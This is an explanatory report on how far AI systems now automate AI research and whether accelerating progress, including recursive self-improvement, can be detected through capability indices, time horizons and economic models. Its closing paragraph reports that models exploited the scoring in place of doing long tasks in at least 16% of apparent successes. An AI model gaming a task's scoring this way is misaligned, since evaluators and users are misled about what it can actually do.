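# Indicators of accelerating AI progress and whether governance can detect them

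## How AI systems are built and where AI now does the work

Companies that develop artificial intelligence use their own AI systems to build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments, repair the software that trains new models and score new models' answers. AI research automation is the share of the work of developing AI systems that AI systems do. That share has grown quickly since the start of 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. (R&D stands for research and development.)

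If AI systems began to build better AI than people can, scores on tests of ability would probably climb more steeply from year to year. The computing power needed to reach a given score would fall faster than it already does, and people would make fewer of the decisions in AI development. Most of this information originates inside a handful of companies, whose staff would see it first. Outside evaluators see some of it, on terms that the company sets. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The public sees what a model can do when the company releases it.

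### From research question to release

Today's leading AI systems are built around a large language model, which a glossary from Harvard's Belfer Center defines as a model that learns from large collections of text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of building such a model between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which projects get scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and assemble the data. AI made its largest early contribution to engineering, especially coding, and this pattern is still visible across the stages of development.

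Work on a new model starts with choosing which changes to the data, algorithms or training method are worth testing. In 2022 scientists made that choice themselves. By late 2026 AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. Deciding what to do is the weakest point of OpenAI's automated research system, and people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a news report by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

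In AI research, an experiment often involves changing one thing, training a small model and comparing it with a model that lacks the change. In 2022 people wrote the code for this by hand and watched the runs. Now they hand much of this work to agents, which are programs built on a language model that run commands and edit files over many steps without a person typing each one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. However, Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

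*From Scale to Skill* (TheSequence, 2025) divides the building of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, into two phases. The first is pretraining, which gives the model its general knowledge. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. A run can take three months or more. In 2022 engineers diagnosed the crashes and wrote the filters that selected the text. Today language models do much of the filtering, and agents do some of the diagnosis. When a routine software upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting after another, isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such work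 normally takes two to three days.

Post-training turns this predictor of text into a useful assistant or agent. One part is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from many examples of tasks with correct responses. Another is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A scorer marks each attempt, for example by running the program against a set of tests. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning requires a supply of tasks and a way to score attempts, but nobody has to show the model a correct solution.

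In 2022, the tasks and scores used to train AI models came mostly from people. Contractors wrote sample answers and compared pairs of outputs, and companies trained a scoring model to imitate those preferences. Models now produce both tasks and scores. At a 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company told Toner and colleagues that internal AI tools had helped him generate around a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made alone. By then, language models were also grading solutions on a massive scale.

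Testing shows what the finished model can do and how it misbehaves. In 2022, people wrote the test questions and usually assessed the answers that needed judgement. In late 2026, other models often assess those answers. Anthropic, for instance, uses a Claude model to decide whether a session with its coding agent succeeded, so an AI system produces one of the company's figures for how well AI does its engineering work.

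AI has changed release less than any other stage. Executives still make the decision, as they did in 2022, though their evidence increasingly comes from automated tests. A model that a company uses but has not released is best called an internal model. Researchers often start working with a new model while it is still internal, and Anthropic's chart of its code output marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. An internal model can therefore help build its successor before anyone outside the company has tried it.

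### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI development could accelerate itself is older than the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

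In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes explicit Good's implicit assumption that the process has to repeat. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better at AI research than the one before. Good also doesn't say how long each round takes. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that it is pivotal to any explosion. As long as a round includes a three-month training run, the generation time is at least three months.

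People now call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. Some companies apply it whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been under way for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Ord also defines the term broadly, including cases where people do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

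The broad sense suits Ord's purpose of comparing many kinds of growth, but it works poorly for detection, because if the loop has been running for years, no measurement could mark its arrival. The narrow sense is more useful for detection. It defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then does the same, with little or no human work. Anthropic defines the term in much the same way, and wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it was not inevitable.

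It is still disputed whether today's automation is the early part of Good's loop. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop thought it was. Others saw AI tools in human-driven work as more mundane, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers much faster without causing an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on the risks, the timing and whether an explosion is possible.

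### Why automation need not bring acceleration

Part of that dispute is about arithmetic. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress above the rate in a stated baseline period. Automation alone does not show acceleration, because if AI does 90% of the work, progress may be much faster or its rate may not have changed.

Suppose a company needs 100 working days to get from one improvement to the next. Tasks that AI can do, such as writing code and running tests, take 90 of those days. The other ten are for deciding what to try and whether to believe the result, which only people can do, and the steps cannot overlap. If AI does its part ten times faster than people did, the cycle takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so the company moves a little over five times faster. If AI does its part instantly, the cycle still takes ten days, and the gain is tenfold. Better AI cannot increase that gain unless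 it also takes over some of the work people do in those ten days.

Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the original time by a factor *k*, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*),

which can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). The ceiling is 10 when *p* is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. The last few points of automation therefore matter far more than the first fifty.

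That example depends on measuring the 90% in days. If AI instead does 90% of the tasks by number, and those tasks used to take only a fifth of the time, even doing them instantly would make the company just 1.25 times faster. If engineers write the code for the next experiment while the current one occupies all the chips, automating the coding would not bring the next model forward at all, because the next experiment would still have to wait for the chips. The claim that AI does 90% of the work could describe any of these cases.

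Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same reasoning to the company's figures: if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. Kwa adds that some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this analysis.

A reasonable reply is that engineers who no longer write code can spend the day on the remaining tasks, so more people work on the slow tenth. Anthropic argues along these lines that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because each person would steer far more work. How much this helps depends on what the slow tenth consists of. Code review is fairly easy to divide among many people, but choosing a research direction is hard to divide, and Chan and colleagues point out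 that extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts. Where the constraint is a shortage of chips or the length of a training run, extra people help only if they find a way to use fewer chips or shorten the run.

### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for something that cannot be measured directly, such as the overall rate of AI progress. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, and a lagging indicator moves after it. For an acceleration that AI itself causes, the share of research done by AI is a leading indicator, because AI has to take on the work before it can speed that work up. The test scores of released models are lagging indicators, because by the time they start rising faster, the company has already trained the model, tested it and often put it to use.

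The same indicator can lag one change and lead another. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) classes scores on research tasks, gains in computing efficiency and staff opinions as "lagging proxies" for automation. This seems right for efficiency, since the gain appears only once the new methods work. It is less clearly true of test scores, because a model may well pass a test of research skill before staff trust it with real research. An efficiency gain that lags automation inside the company may still come well before anything the public can observe.

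Early signals are also easier to misread. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, may not reflect automation in real research. They propose that companies also track measures such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

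More data may not resolve experts' disagreement about acceleration. Toner and colleagues observe that people who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same figures can fit both views. For example, someone who believes that the last tenth of the work limits the speed of progress can see 90% of the work automated and still consistently expect no great change.

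Three shifts need separate indicators because each can happen without the others. AI progress could speed up. AI systems could become better than engineers at designing their successors. Machine evaluation, in which AI systems instead of people judge the outputs of other AI systems, could come to dominate training. A large purchase of chips could speed up progress while engineers still design everything. A company could hand nearly all its grading to models without making faster progress. An AI system could out-design the engineers at a company that has too few chips to test the system's designs, and public benchmark scores would barely move.

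## What acceleration means and how much faster research must be to cause it

Whether AI progress has accelerated depends on the measure, its scale, the baseline period, and how the later rate compares with the baseline rate. Nobody can check a claim that leaves out any of these.

Suppose the longest task a model can finish rises from one hour to two, then four, then eight over three years. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because the yearly gains are one, two and four, but steady if measured in doublings, because there is one each year. Forecasters mostly count doublings, because the inputs to AI, such as chips and staff, also grow by a multiple each year. The rate of progress is then a proportional growth rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score, already uses roughly this kind of scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*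 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a regression implying that ten times as much training compute goes with about 15 more ECI points. A constant yearly gain in points therefore already reflects exponential growth in model inputs.

Whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the baseline as much as the scale. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's figures that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023. The recent rate is 1.5 times as fast as the long baseline, but a chart that starts in 2023 shows only a 131-day doubling and no acceleration. Very short windows can mislead even more. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) reports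 that Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter, which compounds to an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd thinks this growth is unlikely to last because there are not enough chips.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled is also sensitive to method. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

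### Growth rates in effective compute

A doubling of overall progress requires more than a doubling of software progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software:

*E* = *T* × *S*.

When two quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add, so *g*<sub>E</sub> = *g*<sub>T</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub>. Now let total growth double while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If software growth rises by a factor *m*, then

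2(*g*<sub>T</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub>) = *g*<sub>T</sub> + *m* *g*<sub>S</sub>, and so *m* = 2 + *g*<sub>T</sub>/*g*<sub>S</sub>.

Software growth has to double and also make up the extra growth that compute does not supply. *m* is 2.5 if compute was growing half as fast as software, and 3 if the two were growing equally fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give figures that fit this range. They put growth in training compute at about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and Anthropic informally estimated a further threefold gain from post-training. Together, these gains multiply effective compute about 40-fold a year. Doubling that growth rate would square the yearly multiple, to about 1,640-fold. If training compute still grew 4.5-fold, software's contribution would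 have to rise from ninefold to about 365-fold a year, which makes *m* about 2.7. Without the informal post-training estimate, *m* rises to about 3.4.

This accounting treats software gains as equally useful at every scale of training, which is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found pretraining algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Some new methods help only in very large training runs. The accounting therefore counts as software gains some improvements that depended on growing compute, and a company whose compute stopped growing would lose part of them.

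### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, takes the calculation one step further back, to the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she starts from the doubling in the pace of overall progress, which implies software progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the doubling and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

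Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to better software. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. If labour has weight *a* and experiment compute has weight 1 − *a*, and experiment compute stays on its old path, a labour uplift of *U* speeds up software by *U*<sup>*a*</sup>. Turning this round gives

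*U* = *m*<sup>1/*a*</sup>.

With equal weights, *a* is 0.5 and the required uplift is the square of the software speed-up, so doubling software progress requires an uplift of 4 and tripling it requires an uplift of 9. Other weights give very different answers.

| Software speed-up | Uplift if labour's weight is 0.3 | Uplift if it is 0.5 | Uplift if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 4 | 2.7 |
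| 2.5 times | 21 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |

The weight on researchers' labour may be below 0.5. Under a Cobb–Douglas function, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. This share is only a rough guide to the weight, because the cost of training includes more than research. If the weight is about a third, doubling overall progress requires an uplift well above 10 from the first day.

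Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so research input must grow faster to sustain it. Suppose the combined input of staff and experiment compute used to double each year, just enough to keep software progress steady. If software now advances twice as fast, the input must double every six months. Staff and chips still grow at the old rate, so AI must make up the difference. If staff and compute are weighted equally, the required uplift rises from 4 to 8 after six months and to 16 after a year. If software advances three times as fast, it rises from 9 to 36 in the first six months.

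Cotra settles on an uplift of about 10, which she calls very uncertain. It means that each researcher would get ten days of work done in every calendar day. This is more than a tenfold larger staff would achieve, because a larger team loses much of its effort to duplication and coordination. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match, though this holds only if labour's weight is near 0.5. With the growth rates from MacAskill and Moorhouse, and before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast at a weight of 0.3, 2.5 times at 0.5 and 3.8 times at 0.7. Kwa (2026) infers an uplift of more than 2 from Anthropic's code output, a lower bound that rules out none of these figures.

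The derivation also assumes that AI caused the speed-up and works backwards to the uplift that would explain it, so it can't serve as evidence that AI was the cause. Extra experiment compute could explain part of the speed-up too. With equal weights, a company that had twice the experiment compute its old trend implied would need only half the labour uplift. The calculation is more useful as a consistency check. If a careful study put the uplift at 1.5, AI could hardly explain a doubling of progress, and researchers would look to chips or data for the cause.

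### One-off and self-sustaining speed-ups

A one-time, permanent tenfold increase in researchers' productivity would speed up a company's software progress only temporarily. With equal weights on labour and compute, progress would jump to about three times its old pace. The easy ideas would then run out sooner, and the pace would gradually fall back to roughly its old rate, which growth in staff and chips can support. The company would remain ahead of where the old trend would have put it.

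Full automation of AI research could cause a much bigger jump of this kind. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Whether the pace then keeps rising is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

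For software, acceleration depends on one number, the returns parameter *r*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines *r* as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much AI research, either because the AI needs less compute to run or because its work is better.

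They illustrate it with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finishes in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before, the whole infinite series would end after eight months, although physical limits would stop it sooner.

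In the fizzling case, each doubling needs three times the effort of the one before, so *r* is about 0.6. In the accelerating case, each needs 1.5 times the effort, so *r* is about 1.7. The dividing line is an *r* of exactly 1. Each doubling then needs twice the effort of the one before, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so growth stays exponential.

Software can still improve quickly for a year when *r* is below 1. If software doubles in the first month after full automation and *r* is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about 30-fold in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare very roughly with the current yearly gain from software and hardware together. With an *r* of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. An observer with only the first two months of data would struggle to tell an *r* of 0.7 from an *r* of 1.

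Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, usually counted in people. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures upwards to a best guess of 1 to 4, because they mostly leave out post-training and new capabilities.

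They also saw that the main weakness in the evidence was that all these gains came while computing power was growing fast, and the method counts whatever the extra hardware made possible as the researchers' work. Allowing for fixed hardware, they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes values on both sides of the threshold for an explosion. A later estimate for language models, which Tadepalli cites, is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. It looks more favourable to an explosion, but it has the same problem with growing hardware.

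The parameter describes research that AI has fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would make the loop sustain itself while people still do much of the research. Their condition is that the product of three quantities is at least 1: the return to research, the increase in research effort per ECI point, and the ECI points gained from better software. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the ECI gain from better software at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

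For comparison, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported in spring 2026 and spread it over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gives 9% a point. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. To reach 15% a point, research effort would have needed to rise about tenfold over those 16 points. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was strengthening. An average over 16 points can't show whether the gain exceeded 15% a point over the most recent few.

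### Loops through chips

The software loop needs no new hardware, because better algorithms run on chips a company already has. AI could also speed up its own development by helping to design chips that do more computing for the same money. Past returns to hardware research look high. Davidson estimated that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for AI chips, though Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high. But a better chip design can't help with research until the chips are manufactured.

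The remaining loop runs through chip production. More capable AI brings in more money, which companies spend on chips to train still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening inside AI companies, although investors still finance most of the spending. They expect these wider economic loops to be slower than the one through software.

In their extended model, acceleration sustains itself when the loops' combined strength exceeds one, so a software loop too weak to sustain acceleration alone could still contribute to an explosion. New factories, chip orders and power contracts leave public traces, but software can improve without new chips or buildings. Eth and Davidson therefore warn that rules based on computing power would quickly become outdated.

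### Whether experiment compute caps the gain

The main objection to a software explosion is that research needs experiments, which need chips, and more thinking cannot replace those experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, abundant labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute limits output however much labour is added.

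Cotra's Cobb–Douglas assumption corresponds to a *σ* of 1, where there is no limit to how much additional labour can speed up software progress. At a *σ* of 0.5 with equal weights, a tenfold labour uplift makes software progress 1.8 times as fast, and an infinite uplift makes it twice as fast. Doubling overall progress requires a 2.5-fold software speed-up, which no amount of AI labour could produce in this case unless experiment compute also grew faster.

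*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate *σ* from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. The result depends on how compute is measured. Using raw compute, the paper estimates a *σ* of 2.58, which would make compute and staff good substitutes, because computing became far cheaper relative to wages and the companies shifted towards it. The estimate is indistinguishable from zero when the paper instead counts experiments at the scale of frontier models. As those models grew, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept spending a larger share on experiments, which suggests they could not do without them.

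The choice between these versions nearly determines whether an explosion is possible in theory. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that even a constant human workforce would cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Their data are too weak to rely on that heavily. The regressions use 27 company-years of data, and the staff counts include salespeople as well as researchers. They also lack figures for research compute, so they assume it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong constant would not bias *σ*, but a ratio that changed over the decade could, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

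Eth and Davidson reply to the objection that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. They also argue that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. By thinking more carefully, researchers can also remove bugs before a run starts and stop a failing run early. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* similarly said that better design and fewer subtle bugs could ease the bottlenecks they named, which were large experiments, running time and the collection of real-world data.

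The reply about cheaper experiments is weaker than it looks because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, an efficiency gain improves the experiment and the frontier model alike. The number of frontier-scale experiments a company can afford therefore stays the same, and the gain helps only if results from smaller experiments extrapolate well enough to frontier scale. A small test seems sufficient for some changes, such as a faster way to run the same calculation, but it will mislead researchers about methods that only work at large scale.

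A new model can take months to train, which could also limit acceleration. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could split its efficiency gains between shorter training runs and stronger models. For example, a 30-fold improvement could make the next run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a stronger model. They think training time is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it.

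Research tasks that progress slowly can also impose a ceiling. Tadepalli models AI research as many tasks that all have to be done, and finds that a software explosion must meet two requirements at once. AI has to take over more of the tasks, or the ones left to people will limit progress. Each chip also has to do more research on the automated tasks, or a fixed AI workforce will be spread more thinly as more tasks are automated. Each requirement has its own returns ratio, which must exceed 1. From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates ratios of 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 for chip efficiency on automated tasks.

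Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. The model answers the weak-link objection but not the one about experiments, because it leaves out limits on experiment and training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possible growth spurt. If a training system has two necessary parts and AI can improve only one of them, progress accelerates while that part uses most of the resources, then stalls once the other part does. A part that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, so an early acceleration might consist largely of gains that will run out.

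### Observations that would separate the two views

If compute limits software progress, labour uplift should keep rising while software progress levels off. Researchers would report being 20 or 50 times as productive, but the compute needed for a fixed result would fall no faster than before. If the loop is as strong as Cotra fears, software progress should keep rising with the uplift, even when a company's supply of chips grows slowly. A chip shortage would help distinguish these cases because it would hold hardware nearly fixed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. That is evidence against a low ceiling, but only weak evidence about one that would take effect at 20 times today's uplift.

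The most valuable thing to measure is probably how quickly frontier models become more efficient at fixed tasks. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

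A company could test directly whether AI labour can substitute for experiment compute by giving some teams extra AI labour, others extra compute and others both, then comparing their progress. If extra labour alone achieved little but labour and compute together achieved a lot, that would show that compute limits what extra labour can achieve. Where the experiment would cost too much, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

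Data on spending would also help, since companies presumably put chips where they expect the most progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share itself, and a 100-fold rise from 0.01% would still be 1%.

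## Measuring whether AI capabilities are improving faster

To tell whether AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers need a scale that covers both old and new models. A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough, because early models score close to zero and within a few years, sometimes months, the best models score close to 100% and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one capability index, or measure the length of the tasks a model can finish.

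### Building a capability index

Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and model B scores 40% on a hard one. Those scores alone don't show which model is better. But if model C scored 85% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, then A looks slightly better than C and B looks much better, so B is probably better than A. An index makes this kind of comparison across a table of scores at once.

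Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Release dates and training compute play no part in the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves. The researchers left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because overlap between tests is what ties the scale together.

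The equation fixes only the distances between models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes the continuously updated version, the ECI, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI therefore separates models clearly when they are near its level of difficulty, but it provides little information about models far above or below that level.

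A single overall score cannot fully describe a model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index with more coding tests would have ranked the two models differently. Still, Ho and colleagues found that the overall score accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

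### The trend and the latest scores

The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by about 6 points a year.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted in September gave an expected score of 168 for the date of Fable 5.2's record, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the range, about five months ahead of the line.

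Part of that lead may come from changes to the scale. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive, and Globaia, a site that charts the data, notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in mid-September to 166 in the standings that Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave in *The Epoch Brief* in late October. GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169 by November. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. It is fairer to compare Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra's revised score, which it beat by 5 points after about two months. The trend would have added a little over 2 points in that time. The result still looks like a jump, but about half the size that the September line suggests.

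### Time horizons

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, a more concrete unit than index points. A 16-hour horizon refers to work that would take a skilled human 16 hours, though the model may finish it much sooner.

METR starts with a suite of software and research tasks that it can score. Skilled people attempt many of them, and METR records how long they take. For the rest it estimates a time. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer:

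P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. With *h* at 16 hours and *β* at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours. Real models are similar. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 80% horizons of three to four hours for models whose 50% horizons METR judged likely to be 16 hours or more. METR has found that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so models have not become more reliable relative to the length of task they can complete half the time.

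METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with a larger task suite, gives a doubling time for AI time horizons of 196 days on the long-run trend, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's later fit for the period since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.6-fold on the long-run trend.

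The change of tasks explains about half of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new one, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

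The index and the time horizon largely move together. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in (logarithmic) time horizons. When both measures appear to speed up, the second therefore adds less evidence of acceleration than an unrelated test would.

### Limits at the frontier

Both measures are weakest for the newest models, where an acceleration would first appear. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. This 13-fold range equals about 16 months of progress at the recent doubling time. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

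METR has too few long tasks to measure long time horizons more precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the original suite consisted mostly of tasks that took people eight hours or less. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The longest task takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. When a model solves nearly everything in the suite, the task length at which it would succeed half the time exceeds that of any task in the suite, so METR has to extrapolate. Models with 40-hour and 100-hour horizons could then get much the same result. The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer because it falls at shorter task lengths, where METR has more tasks.

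Small choices in the analysis also matter more for long tasks. METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered it to 12 hours after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task in at least 16% of the apparent successes.

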